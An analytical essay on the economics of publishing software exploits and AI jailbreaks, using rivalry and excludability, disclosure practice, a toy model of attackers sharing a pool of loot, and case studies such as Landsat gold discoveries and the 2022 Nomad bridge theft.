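# Publishing exploits and jailbreaks: knowledge attackers can share, gains they may have to divide

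## What is shared, and what is used up, when a flaw is published?

Security researchers who find a software flaw have to decide whom to tell. If they publish the details, defenders can protect themselves sooner, but attackers can read the details too. People who find ways around the safeguards of AI models face a similar choice. How much harm publication does depends partly on how many attackers learn of the flaw and partly on whether those attackers interfere with one another.

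Copying a treasure map takes nothing from the original, but the first person to reach the chest takes all the treasure. If a published flaw is like such a map, publication means that more people search for the same treasure. A flaw could instead be like a recipe, which any number of people can use to make dinner, in which case each new reader adds to the total gain.

### Two properties, four kinds of good

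Economists use two properties to describe goods like the map and the chest. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *nonrival* if it doesn't. A good is *excludable* if someone can keep people from using it. The law professor James Stern thinks writers on intellectual property often confuse the two properties. In *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry* (2024), he illustrates the difference with a lighthouse whose beam is visible only through special glasses. Its owner can exclude ships that don't pay, yet any number of paying ships can steer by the same light.

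In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, which looks back on a 1990 paper about economic growth, Romer treats rivalry as depending on what production makes possible and excludability as depending on which rules people choose. This distinction applies well to software flaws. Vendors and researchers can't decide that attack code will run out after fifty uses, but they can decide who sees it and when, so a disclosure policy is always a policy about exclusion. Brandeis University's *The Economics of Ideas* explains that Romer also thinks of ideas as instructions for combining limited physical resources. Attack code is literally a set of instructions that can be copied freely, while the attacker's hours and the victim's bank balance are limited.

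The two properties combine into four kinds of good:

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a bug bounty payment | Common-pool resource: people who fall for phishing |
| **Nonrival** | Club good: flaw reports for a firm's clients | Public good: an open catalog of known flaws |

A bug bounty is money that a software supplier pays for the report of a flaw. The supplier chooses who gets it and cannot pay out the same dollar twice. Club goods turn up in the private trade in such reports. Kannan and Telang describe firms such as iDefense, which reward people for reporting vulnerabilities to them and pass the information to their own clients. One more client leaves the others no worse informed, but outsiders get nothing. The CVE Program, by contrast, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier and a record that anyone can look up. The US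 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, calls this data a public good that must stay free and open. (Free to read is not free to run: the agency adds that the program needs continuing investment.)

The common-pool case comes closest to the treasure chest. Phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords and account details, is an example. Anyone can take it up, and the supply of gullible account holders is limited and recovers slowly. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, argue that phishers therefore behave like herders on an open pasture. Each takes as much as possible, and together they overuse the pool, so it yields far less than it could. The number of phishers stabilizes only when the average phisher earns no more than the same effort would bring in elsewhere. Schneier, in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*,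 passes on an essay that extends the argument to spam and password theft, where a few criminals do well and most make little profit.

Legal scholars commonly hold that information cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, and Bracha's *Give Us Back Our Tragedy* states that view outright. Phishing is consistent with it, because phishers deplete the shared pool of victims but do not use up the know-how, which is in the opposite row of the table. The same split can occur with any flaw. An exploit that a small circle keeps to itself is a club good, and publishing it makes it a public good in the technical sense, but the money that attackers make with it may be as rival as before.

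### What people find, and how they disclose it

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend to allow. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines the term more broadly, as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows someone to violate a stated or implied security policy, which includes bad configuration as well as faulty code. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A *proof of concept* is a demonstration exploit, which researchers often publish to show that a flaw is real.

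An attacker still has work to do before any of these becomes an attack. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2005) lists learning about the vulnerability, deciding whether it is worth using, writing or improving the code, and deploying it. A published proof of concept reduces some of this work but not the rest.

A *patch* is a change that removes a flaw or blocks its use. While no patch exists, the flaw is a *zero-day*. An *n-day* is a publicly known flaw, usually with a patch that not everyone has installed. N-days stay useful to attackers because an update protects only the customers who install it, while the disclosure that comes with it helps hackers work backward to the flaw. Fershtman, Gandal and Choi include both effects in their economic model in *Network Security*.

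Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging component Log4j, illustrates how little control anyone has after publication. Haynes (2022), in *Log4j Proved Public Disclosure Still Helps Attackers*, dates the start of the scramble to 2:25 p.m. on December 9, 2021, when a tweet linked to a zero-day proof of concept. The tweet and the code later disappeared from their original locations, but by then more proofs of concept were appearing and companies were patching repeatedly.

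The AI counterpart is a *jailbreak*, an input or method that gets a model to give help its developer has trained or set it to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works across many different forbidden requests. Developers can often change a model that runs on their own servers, but anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, and its developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. AI flaws may also lack an obvious owner. CERT/CC once published a notice about a weakness common to every classifier trained by gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors. The center then had to ask whom to coordinate with, since even the method's inventors could not have repaired the systems already in use.

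*Full disclosure* means publishing the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* defines it as including the proof of concept, with the vendor typically getting less than a day's warning or none. Frustration with vendors helped make the practice popular. According to an article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, vendors had a bad record with reported bugs, and researchers responded by posting everything publicly, sometimes with working exploit code, to prod them into acting.

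*Coordinated disclosure* means telling the vendor privately first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC notes that the published report typically omits critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow down people who would rebuild the exploit. A 90-day deadline seems to have become the workable compromise for most software bugs, according to *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, an essay from the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. Its author argues against keeping bug details quiet, because silence mostly helps advanced attackers, but sees valid arguments on both sides about adding a fully working exploit. Researchers can therefore choose how much to publish, from the mere existence of a flaw to a working exploit.

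An *embargo* is an agreed period in which those told of a flaw keep it secret. It excludes others from the knowledge, but imperfectly. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, warns that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, and that long ones do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently. Security people call this *rediscovery*. As CERT/CC puts it, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." An embargo also depends on consent. In *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC says it knows of no requirement that finders report to the vendor, and accepts that going public can be a valid choice.

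### Frischmann and Kathy on what can run out

The knowledge can be called nonrival and the money rival, but people don't always agree on what "rival" applies to. Brett Frischmann, a law professor, and a commenter named Kathy found that they disagreed about this when they tried to define the term on a law blog in 2005.

Frischmann (2005), in *Ideas and (non)rivalry*, started from the standard position that ideas are nonrival because it costs nothing to let one more person consume an idea that already exists. Frischmann was puzzled that some people deny this, and suggested that they might be thinking of the idea's value, which is finite, so that whatever share one person gets is unavailable to anyone else. A reader objected that value need not shrink with use, and pointed to Coca-Cola's brand and Disney's stories. Frischmann granted that Disney can make more money as more people watch, but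 held that any particular sale goes either to Disney or to a pirate, and that in this sense "ideas are nonrival but value ($) is rival."

Kathy instead treated rivalry as a property of uses rather than things. Eating an apple is a rival use, but any number of people can paint or admire it. Ideas also have both kinds of use. Everyone can think about the same idea at once, but only one person can earn a doctorate with it, because universities do not accept the same thesis twice.

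Frischmann replied that the thesis rule is a social convention about credit. Anyone can still write the thesis, though perhaps to no benefit. Rivalry depends on the marginal cost of letting another person use the good. The benefit to that person is separate and can fall to zero even when the marginal cost is zero.

Kathy then asked what unit the marginal cost refers to. If *c*(*q*) is the cost of supplying a quantity *q*, a good is nonrival when d*c*/d*q* = 0. This holds when *q* counts the people who know an idea, but not when it counts the dissertations based on it, because the cost of the second dissertation is in effect infinite. The test therefore requires choosing a unit, which means choosing a use. Frischmann agreed that a different *q* means a different good, but did not see how rivalry among the things people make with an idea could make the idea itself rival.

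Knowledge of an exploit is nonrival, meaning that another attacker can learn how it works without taking that knowledge away from the others. Whether the payoff is rival depends on how the exploit is used. If attackers use it to steal the contents of a given account, for example, only one of them can succeed.

Frischmann's formula, that value is rival, is too weak to settle the matter. Only one person can have a given dollar, whether it was made with a recipe or found with a treasure map. The formula leaves open whether a new attacker takes money that an earlier one would have had or finds new money. Naming the use, as Kathy insists we do, raises that question directly. But calling the *exploit* rival because some of its uses are would hide the fact that copies don't wear out with use, which makes publication so hard to undo.

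Stern defines rivalry more broadly than Kathy does, and too broadly for this purpose. He counts a resource as rival whenever one person wants to use it and another wants that person not to. Since every victim objects to an attack, every exploit would then be rival, and the word could no longer distinguish attackers who compete from attackers who do not. Stern's own purpose is different: he is asking whether information creates the sort of conflicts that property law exists to settle. His point that rivalry can change over time is still useful here. New England's mill owners could share a river because one mill's wheel left the water for the next, but farmers in the dry West could not, because they diverted the water onto their crops. In a footnote, he adds that even the mill owners would be indifferent to each other only if they were not competing in the same market. Two criminals with the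 same exploit are in much the same position as two mills that have all the water they want but compete for the same grain.

### Three separate questions

With the treasure map, the knowledge spreads freely, its users reduce each other's gains from the chest, and the victims lose no more when there are more users. For software flaws and jailbreaks, each of these three points needs its own evidence.

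An idea that is free to copy can still be costly to spread. Frischmann pointed out that anyone may use Einstein's theory of relativity, but teaching someone enough physics to benefit from it can be expensive. Similarly, a written description that only a few specialists can use to exploit a flaw may spread much more slowly than a tool that runs at the press of a button, even if both are free to download.

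Suppose that *n* attackers know of a flaw, that each gains *g*(*n*), and that the victims together lose *L*(*n*). If the attackers evenly split a fixed amount *V*, then *g*(*n*) = *V*/*n*, and their total gain stays at *V* however many of them know of the flaw. If one attacker's use of the flaw doesn't reduce what the others gain, *g* does not depend on *n*, and the total gain grows in proportion to *n*. Neither case determines *L*(*n*), because what victims lose can differ from what attackers gain.

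Once a thief empties a cryptocurrency wallet, a second thief gains nothing and the owner loses nothing more. Two gangs inside the same hospital's network may also be rivals, since the hospital is unlikely to pay two full ransoms. But each gang can wreck machines and delay operations, so the hospital is worse off with two than with one. Those who hold a technology can also harm others without taking anything from each other. Several nations can possess nuclear weapons technology at once, as Stern observes, and its use would do great harm to others.

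Evidence that attackers compete is relevant to what they earn, and perhaps to how many of them will bother to attack. It does not yet show that publication is harmless, because what happens to victims has to be measured separately.

### When the comparison would hold

Publishing a flaw can divide the gains from it among more attackers only if readers can use what they learn. If the only people who can follow the description are those who could have found the flaw themselves, publication adds few attackers to share the gains.

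Attackers have to divide the gains only if they also want the same thing. A ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service may use the same flaw to enter a system, the gang to lock files and the service to read email. Neither wants what the other is after, but they can still interfere with each other, for instance if the gang's activity alerts the administrators.

The damage from publication also depends on how much there is to take. The *pool* is the total gain that a flaw makes available to all attackers together, and an attacker's *capacity* is the most that attacker can take from it in the time available. If the first few attackers can take the whole pool, later ones can only take a share from somebody else. If the pool is huge and each attacker can handle only a few victims a week, the newcomers mostly find victims whom nobody would otherwise have reached, and almost everything they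 take adds to the total damage. A patch complicates this by shortening the time available to everyone.

Finally, attackers have to divide a gain only if taking it uses something up. Money leaves an account when a thief moves it. Stolen documents usually stay where they were, and the next intruder can copy them too, so the loot may itself be nonrival even if its resale price falls. An answer from a jailbroken model seems more like a document than like money. Some resources also renew. Frischmann argued that the value of an idea cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons because it is not a renewable resource that people can overuse. The phishing victims that Herley and Florêncio describe are renewable, though only slowly, so attackers who crowd in today can shrink what there is to take next year.

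If attackers have to divide the gains from an exploit, data should show the average attacker's takings falling as the exploit spreads, and the number of victims rising more slowly than the number of attackers. If victims and attackers increase in proportion and average takings hold steady, one attacker's use of the flaw doesn't reduce what others can gain from it.

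## What happens to profits and losses as more attackers learn the same thing?

Many flaws can be exploited by a few attackers without reducing each other's profits, but a larger number start to compete for the same gains. A small model lets us calculate how many attackers it takes for this competition to begin and whether it reduces victims' losses.

### A flaw worth one million dollars

Suppose that a flaw opens a pool of value *V*, that each attacker has the capacity to take at most *k* from it, and that carrying out the attack costs each of them *c*. If *n* attackers know of the flaw and all of them use it, then

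total theft = min(*nk*, *V*),

which means *nk* or *V*, whichever is smaller. If they share equally, each makes a profit of

min(*k*, *V*/*n*) − *c*.

Take an invented case in which the pool is $1,000,000, the capacity is $100,000 and the cost is $20,000.

| Attackers | Total theft | Profit of each | Profit of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 5 | $500,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
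| 10 | $1,000,000 | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| 20 | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| 50 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | −$10,000 | −$1,000,000 |

As the number of attackers grows from one to ten, losses rise tenfold and each attacker still earns $80,000, because they aren't competing with each other. Ten attackers take all the available money, so an eleventh can earn something only at the expense of the other ten. Beyond ten, total theft stays flat and the average profit falls, reaching zero at fifty attackers.

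Competition among attackers therefore doesn't protect victims until the pool is exhausted, and by then they have lost everything the flaw exposed. Low profits also don't imply low losses. If fifty attackers together spend $1,000,000 to steal $1,000,000, they make no profit but their victims still lose $1,000,000, so looking only at the attackers' accounts could make the flaw seem minor.

Attackers begin to compete when their number passes *V*/*k* and stop making money when it reaches *V*/*c*. For disclosure, *V*/*k* matters more. If the pool were $100 million and the capacity still $100,000, each of the first thousand attackers would add $100,000 to the damage before the pool was empty.

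The harm from publishing also depends on how many attackers already know the method. If one does, and publication brings in nine more, the victims lose another $900,000. If ten are already stealing as fast as they can, more attackers don't increase the total stolen. But the eleventh can still expect a profit of about $70,900, which is a good reason to join.

The assumption of equal shares only simplifies the calculation. If attackers arrive in random order and the first ten take everything, each of *n* attackers has a 10/*n* chance of getting $100,000, which gives the same average. But with fifty attackers, ten would make $80,000 each and forty would lose $20,000 each. Interviewing only one of these groups would give a misleading picture of the trade.

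So far the model includes only stolen money. If each intruder also causes damage that costs the victims $5,000 to repair, even when nothing is left to steal, total losses are $1,050,000 with ten attackers and $1,250,000 with fifty. Losses then rise more slowly after the tenth attacker, but they keep rising.

### When publication makes the attack cheaper

A published exploit tells its readers about the flaw and also saves them work. Suppose it lowers *c* from $20,000 to $5,000. Attackers now break even when there are 200 of them rather than 50. If enough of them come to use up the profit, they still spend a total of $1,000,000 to steal $1,000,000, so the lower cost brings in more attackers without raising their total profit. Victims lose more, however, if each intrusion also causes damage. At $5,000 in repairs per intruder, total losses at the break-even point rise from $1,250,000 to $2,000,000.

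Lowering the cost of an attack does much more harm if nobody could profit from the attack before. Suppose everyone has heard of the flaw, but turning it into an attack costs $120,000. That is more than any one attacker can steal, so nobody who is after money will try. If someone publishes a tool that lowers the cost to $20,000, theft can go from nothing to the full $1,000,000 without anyone learning of a new flaw. Lower costs can also make small pools worth attacking. A flaw that exposes only $15,000 isn't worth an attack that costs $20,000, but if the cost falls to $5,000, two attackers can split the money and each make a small profit.

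Published tools can also raise *k*, for example by automating the search for victims. If one attacker can now take $500,000, two can empty the pool, and someone who already knew about the flaw steals five times as much as before. Counting the people who know of a flaw can therefore miss much of publication's effect.

### Knowledge that only moves wealth around

Knowing about the flaw is worth $70,900 to the eleventh attacker, but it leaves the attackers as a group $20,000 worse off, because one more of them has paid the cost of an attack and the total haul hasn't grown. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found the same gap between private and collective value in legal markets.

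The economist Hirshleifer distinguished *foreknowledge* from *discovery*. Foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually see, such as next year's weather, so its only advantage is a head start. Discovery is recognizing something that may already exist but will not become apparent on its own, such as the properties of a material.

To show what foreknowledge is worth, Hirshleifer imagined a community that owns only corn. Each person has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good, or 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. One person secretly learns that conditions will be good. Nobody else knows that bad-year claims are worthless, so this person sells claims to 80 bad-year units and uses the proceeds to buy claims to about 133 extra good-year units. The harvest is no bigger, so the neighbors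 end up with 133 fewer units between them.

If everybody hears the news at the same time, prices adjust at once and they all end up with the corn they had anyway. Hirshleifer concluded that the community should be willing to pay nothing for the announcement.

The answer changes if people can use the news to change what they produce. In a second version of the example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will come if the year is good or if it is bad. At the original prices, everyone prepares for a bad year. If they all learn that the year will be good, they switch, and the community has more corn. But if only one person knows, that person still prepares for a bad year, because the neighbors will pay the old price for claims to the extra corn. Secret knowledge can therefore make its owner rich without changing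 what anyone produces.

With software, it is mostly defenders who can do something useful with the news, such as switching off a vulnerable service. Publication has social value insofar as it reaches them in time. If it reaches only attackers, it increases theft while the pool lasts and afterwards only changes who gets the money.

A software flaw is a discovery in Hirshleifer's sense, because it exists in the code whether or not anyone notices. But if others will soon find it anyway, the first finder has little more than a head start, and the knowledge is worth about as much as foreknowledge. Hirshleifer thought that the incentive to search could exceed the social value of the result for both discovery and foreknowledge. For example, a lone attacker in the model would pay up to $80,000 to learn of the flaw, although society would be better off if the attacker never learned of it.

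Hirshleifer also noticed something like capacity: speculators can bet only what they have, which may be very little. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years on largely fruitless attempts to stop infringements. But he was also the first to know that cotton land and shipping sites were about to change in value, and he could have speculated on them. Speculators with little money can escape the limit by selling the information, if they can persuade a buyer that it is real.

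In the model, a lone holder of the exploit earns $80,000 by using it and could sell it to nine buyers for up to $80,000 each, for a total of $800,000. A tenth buyer would bring the number of attackers to eleven and reduce their combined profit to $780,000. A seller able to charge the full value would therefore stop at nine buyers, when there are just enough attackers to empty the pool. Publication sets no such limit, but attackers beyond the first ten don't add to the victims' losses because the pool is already empty.

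Attackers may also misjudge their chances. Hirshleifer gave the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces knowledge worth $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 won't pay for the race alone, but several owners who are each sure of having the fastest horse will share the cost. Similarly, if attackers each expect to be among the first ten, their number could rise well past fifty.

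Hirshleifer's argument applies only partly to crime. It treats a transfer as neutral because one person's gain cancels another's loss, but nobody would count what thieves steal as a benefit of a disclosure policy. Even for ordinary markets, economists haven't settled what policies should follow. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that technology has made information much cheaper to acquire, and that proposals for asset markets range from subsidizing its acquisition to taxing trades based on it. They say the welfare effects of these policies remain largely unexplored.

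### Where the profit goes

The fall in attackers' profits as their number rises from ten to fifty is a case of *rent dissipation*, the loss of profit when rivals spend more and more to win the same limited gain. The standard example is fishing. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call overexploitation of fisheries reflects the fact that the sea's natural resources yield no economic rent. Rent here means what is left after paying for boats, fuel and labor at the rates they could earn elsewhere.

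Gordon modeled cost and revenue as functions of how much people fish, accounting for how fishing depletes the stock and makes the next fish harder to catch. At some level of effort, fishing yields a rent. Copes (1972), in *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation*, describes how this rent then attracts more labor and capital because nobody can keep newcomers out.

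Suppose each boat in a fishery lands $100,000 of fish a year, minus $1,000 for every boat in the fleet, and costs $20,000 a year to run. Forty boats land $60,000 each, or $2,400,000 in total, and make a joint profit of $1,600,000. An owner of the whole fishery would stop there, because more boats would reduce the profit. If anyone can join, boats keep coming until there are eighty. Each then lands $20,000, which leaves no profit, and the fleet's total catch is worth $1,600,000, a third less than with forty boats.

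In the exploit model, crowding doesn't change the total amount stolen. But the total might fall, as the catch can in an overcrowded fishery, if too many attackers make potential victims wary. Phishers, for example, can run out of people who still believe their messages. Such a decline can help only people who haven't yet been robbed, and if the pool of victims doesn't refill, few of them are left by the time attackers are crowding each other.

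A gang's sole control of an exploit also differs from sole ownership of a fishery. The fishery's owner has a reason to leave fish in the sea to breed, but the gang has no reason to leave money in accounts it can empty only once. It would send ten attackers instead of fifty and keep the $800,000.

Gordon's result depends on free entry rather than on sharing itself. Karpoff (2021) considers Garrett Hardin's more famous 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons conceptually flawed because it blames free will in a world of limited capacity, and contrasts it with an earlier literature on property rights that includes Gordon's work. Bishop complains that economists confuse common property with a free-for-all, although institutions for sharing resources have long served people well. Attackers, too, might divide the victims among themselves and keep their profit. We therefore can't work out how much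 attackers waste in fighting over an exploit just from the number who know it.

All the attackers in the model pay the same fixed cost, but real attackers can choose how much effort to put in. Economists often study this choice with a contest for a prize worth 1, in which each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of the total effort. If *n* players choose their efforts without seeing each other's, their total effort is worth (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, so two players waste half of it and ten waste nine-tenths.

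Hinnosaar (2016), in *Optimal sequential contests*, found that when players move in turn and can see what earlier ones have spent, the early players try harder to discourage later ones, and total effort rises. Five players moving in turn spend more in total than twenty-four who move at once, and fourteen spend more than 16,000 who move at once. The early players also earn more than the late ones. A handful of attackers who can watch each other might therefore use up nearly the whole gain, which takes fifty attackers in the simpler model. However, the sequential model assumes that everyone wants a single prize, and attackers have no reason to compete for one when there are fewer than *V*/*k* of them.

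### Satellite images and gold

We can't tell from models whether a given kind of published knowledge increases attackers' total gains or only divides them among more attackers. Two studies from other fields measured what happened after someone released the equivalent of a map, and their results suggest different answers.

In 1972 NASA launched the first Landsat satellite, which took pictures of the earth's surface that anyone could buy for about $10 to $50. The program's designers had agriculture in mind, but geologists could use the pictures to spot large faults, where minerals often occur. Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, asked whether the pictures helped mining companies find gold.

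Nagaraj divided the land into 9,493 blocks, one for each satellite image, and matched them with a database of 740 significant gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. Some blocks got usable images later than others because tape recorders on the satellites broke down and clouds spoiled many pictures. Since these delays had little to do with where the gold was, Nagaraj could compare blocks that had usable images with blocks that didn't yet have them, accounting for lasting differences between places and worldwide changes from year to year.

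A usable image raised the yearly chance of a discovery by about 0.16 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.19% across all blocks and years. Nagaraj interpreted this as nearly doubling the rate of discovery. The increase appeared after about seven years, roughly how long exploration takes. A second method, based on how cloudy each region usually is, gave a much larger effect, but Nagaraj acknowledged that its assumptions might not hold and relied more on the first.

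Which firms gained more depends on whether the gain is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The industry calls small exploration firms that live on investors' money juniors, and Nagaraj counted all the others, including state enterprises, as seniors. The seniors' rate of discovery rose by 0.12 percentage points and the juniors' by only 0.04, so three-quarters of the extra discoveries went to the seniors. But the juniors had started from almost nothing, so their rate rose by a factor of 5.8, compared with 1.7 for the seniors, and their share of all discoveries went from about one in ten to one in four. Nagaraj and Stern (2020), in *The Economics of Maps*, stress the proportional gain when they summarize the result, which is fair as long as readers keep the seniors' larger absolute gain in mind.

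If exploits work like this, publishing them increases attackers' total gains, because the people already looking could not reach everything there was to find. Less experienced attackers would see the largest proportional gains, but capable ones would still take most of the extra money. Nagaraj also found that the images did not help juniors in places with poor property rights or political instability. Published exploits may likewise not help beginners who can't turn stolen data or account access into cash.

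The comparison has limits. A Landsat image didn't show where the gold was, so a company that used one still had to pay for field samples and drilling, whereas an exploit can come ready to run. Defenders can also move or protect their data after an exploit is published, but landowners didn't move their gold when the images came out. And Nagaraj counted discoveries rather than profits, so the average explorer may have earned more or less than before.

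Public maps can even reduce the number of finds. If twenty firms have no map and are searching twenty regions, each with a 10% chance of containing gold, they spread out and can expect two finds. A map then shows that five of the regions have a 28% chance and the rest only 4%. A firm that shares a good region with three others still has a 7% chance of getting the gold, which is better than 4% alone in a poor one. All twenty firms therefore crowd into the five good regions, and the expected number of finds drops to 1.4.

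A published exploit could likewise draw attackers away from other flaws they would have used. A study that counted only attacks on the published flaw would then overstate the harm from publication, because it would leave out the drop in attacks on other flaws.

### Stock-market patterns after publication

Finance researchers regularly publish patterns that seem to predict which stocks will do better than others. Any investor who reads about a pattern can then trade on it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested how publication affects the returns, using 97 patterns from 80 studies.

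For each pattern, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks the pattern favored most and bet against the fifth it favored least. The average monthly return was 0.582% in the period the original researchers had examined, 0.402% from the end of that period to publication, and 0.264% after publication.

The middle period helps to separate flukes in the original data from the effect of readers trading on the research. A fluke should disappear as soon as the data end, before many people have read about the pattern. A further drop after publication suggests that readers are trading on it. Allowing for differences between the patterns, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns fell by 26% in the middle period and by 58% after publication, both relative to the original level. They attribute at least the difference, 32% of the original return, to trading by people who had learned from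 the research. The effect could be larger because some investors read working papers before a journal prints them.

Other evidence fits this account. After publication, trading in the affected stocks increased, and so did bets against the stocks that the patterns predicted would do poorly. Returns fell more for patterns that had looked especially profitable, and less for patterns in stocks that were hard to trade or unusually risky. A later test, *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, gives more weight to flukes. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much performance deteriorated, with newer patterns deteriorating more. But the other important predictors were related to researchers fitting their patterns too closely to past data.

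If the same pattern held for exploits, publication would lower what each attacker earns, most steeply for lucrative exploits that are easy to use, and some profit would survive wherever attacks remain difficult. The sizes of the two stock-market effects can't be carried over to exploits, but an analyst can use the same study design. That requires knowing what attackers earned before publication as well as after it, because profits from a flaw that researchers noticed at its most profitable moment might have fallen anyway.

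However, McLean and Pontiff measured the return on each dollar invested, so their result is weak evidence about total gains. If enough new money came in, traders as a group could have made more from a pattern after publication even though each dollar earned less. Similarly, average takings per attacker from an exploit could halve while total theft rose, if the number of attackers more than doubled.

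Traders who buy an underpriced stock push its price up, which corrects the mistake they profit from. A thief who uses a software flaw to empty one account, however, leaves the flaw in place for the next. Heavy use may eventually prompt a defender to fix the software, but the defender has to decide to do so, whereas buying the stock moves its price automatically.

### Several people looking for one treasure

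Both studies concern knowledge that people could use once it was public, but attackers also compete earlier, while they are still looking for it. In the theoretical paper *Treasure game*, a prize lies at an unknown point on an island. In each period, every player decides how much of the unsearched ground to cover, at a cost proportional to the area. A player who finds the prize alone keeps it, and the game ends.

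When the players can see where the others have searched, they search too much on a small island, as in a tragedy of the commons, and too little on a large one, because each wants the others to rule out ground first. With three or more players, a larger island can take less time to search than a smaller one.

Announcing that a program has a flaw, without giving details, narrows the search. The theory suggests that people who had been waiting for others to do the tedious work might then rush in. The theory fits a race for a single reward, such as a bug bounty paid only to the first person to report, better than a race to attack. It assumes the search ends once somebody finds the prize, but a second attacker can find the same flaw and still have money to steal.

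In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four play a competitive treasure hunt in the laboratory. Each group searched a board of hexagons, 5% of which hid treasures in clusters of three. The first treasure found in a cluster was worth 320 points and the other two 80 each. In every round, players learned how many points would be deducted for a search, between 5 and 35, and chose whether to search. They could see each other's finds but not each other's failed searches.

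Some groups played with protection, meaning that whoever found the first treasure in a cluster had the sole right to search around it. In the other groups, everyone could use the news of a find. Each condition had fifteen groups, and another 34 people played alone, making 154 players in total.

Economic theory predicts that players will search more for first treasures if nobody can take the rest of the cluster from them. Players searched for first treasures in 60% of the relevant rounds with this protection and 53% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lampert and colleagues think people give too little weight to rare rewards. As a check, they lowered the value of a first treasure from 320 to 260 for people playing alone, which did not significantly change how much those people searched.

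News of a find had a clearer effect. Without protection, players searched in 90% of the rounds right after discovering a cluster, compared with 78% when the area was theirs alone. They also wasted more effort because several players searched in the same place or around the same find. Finding a treasure took 8.4 searches without protection and about 7 with it.

The experiment suggests that publishing one flaw will lead people to look for others nearby, and that many of them will duplicate each other's work. It also suggests that attackers may care more about how often an exploit pays than how much it pays, so a flaw that yields a little money almost every time could attract more of them than the pool model predicts.

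Duplicated work is a pure loss when the searchers are scientists, but when they are criminals, it may do the victims no further harm unless the extra searches turn up something new. The players also knew from the rules that a treasure could be taken only once. Whether this is true of passwords, documents or access to a network depends on who the attackers are and what they want.

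## Which attackers compete for the same gains?

Thieves after the same money compete most directly, and spies copying the same documents compete least. Botnet operators, phishers and ransomware gangs fall in between.

### A fund that anyone could empty

A cryptocurrency *bridge* lets people move value between blockchains, which are public ledgers that record who owns which digital coins. Customers lock coins on one blockchain, and the bridge issues them tokens of the same value on another. The bridge keeps all the locked coins in a common fund, so a flaw in its software can expose them all.

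On August 1, 2022, thieves emptied the fund of a bridge called Nomad. Its balance fell from $190,740,000 to $1,794 within hours, through 1,175 withdrawals, Behnke (2022) reports in *The Nomad Bridge Hack*. The money went to 561 addresses, according to *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024). An address works like an account number, and one person can have many.

Most of the Nomad thieves had not found the flaw. Blockchain transactions are public, so onlookers could see the first theft, copy the transaction and put in their own address. The first thief published the exploit by using it, whereas normally somebody has to decide to publish one. The Record's *'Frenzied mob' steals more than $156 million from crypto platform Nomad* (2022) quotes a message about "random people" taking $3,000 to $20,000 each. Behnke notes that many wallets took exactly $202,440.

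In *Alexander Ben Valerie Block v. State of Israel* (2026), the Supreme Court of Israel summarized the US government's allegations about the first thief, made in an extradition request. According to the request, he tested the flaw six times, depositing coins to avoid detection, and then took just over $2.8 million in four transfers. Other people followed and emptied the fund. In an opinion for the defense, a lawyer argued that the transfers were a lawful use of the bridge's software. If the allegations are true, the person who found the flaw got about 1.5% of the roughly $186 million stolen.

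Security firms and experts traced about 80% of the stolen money to 41 accounts, according to The Record's *FTC orders crypto platform Nomad to distribute $37.5 million after 2022 theft*. That is about $149 million, or $3.6 million per account, more than the alleged finder took. If the other 520 addresses shared the rest, they got about $72,000 each. Finding the flaw therefore gave the finder little advantage over people who copied it quickly.

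Within days, 86 addresses had returned more than $32 million of the money taken, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Crypto Firm Offers Hackers Bounty After Crypto Heist* (2022), and the total later reached about $37.5 million. Much of it came from *white hats*, hackers who had taken coins to keep them from the thieves. The alleged finder of the flaw returned some of his tokens and offered to return the rest if Nomad paid him for pointing it out, but he broke off the talks. Scammers posed as Nomad employees to collect money that other people were trying to return. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, stated in the Federal Register (2025) that users still lost more than $100 million.

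Customers might have kept nearly all their money if the first thief had stopped at $2.8 million and nobody had copied him, although a thief working alone might also have come back for more. As in the pool model, each copier added to the losses until the fund ran out, and further copying was harmless only after that. Spreading the knowledge therefore did enormous damage even though the money was completely rival.

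Rivalry did help the customers in one way, because white-hat hackers could protect part of the fund by taking coins before thieves did. The same tactic wouldn't protect a secret document, because spies could still copy it after someone else had.

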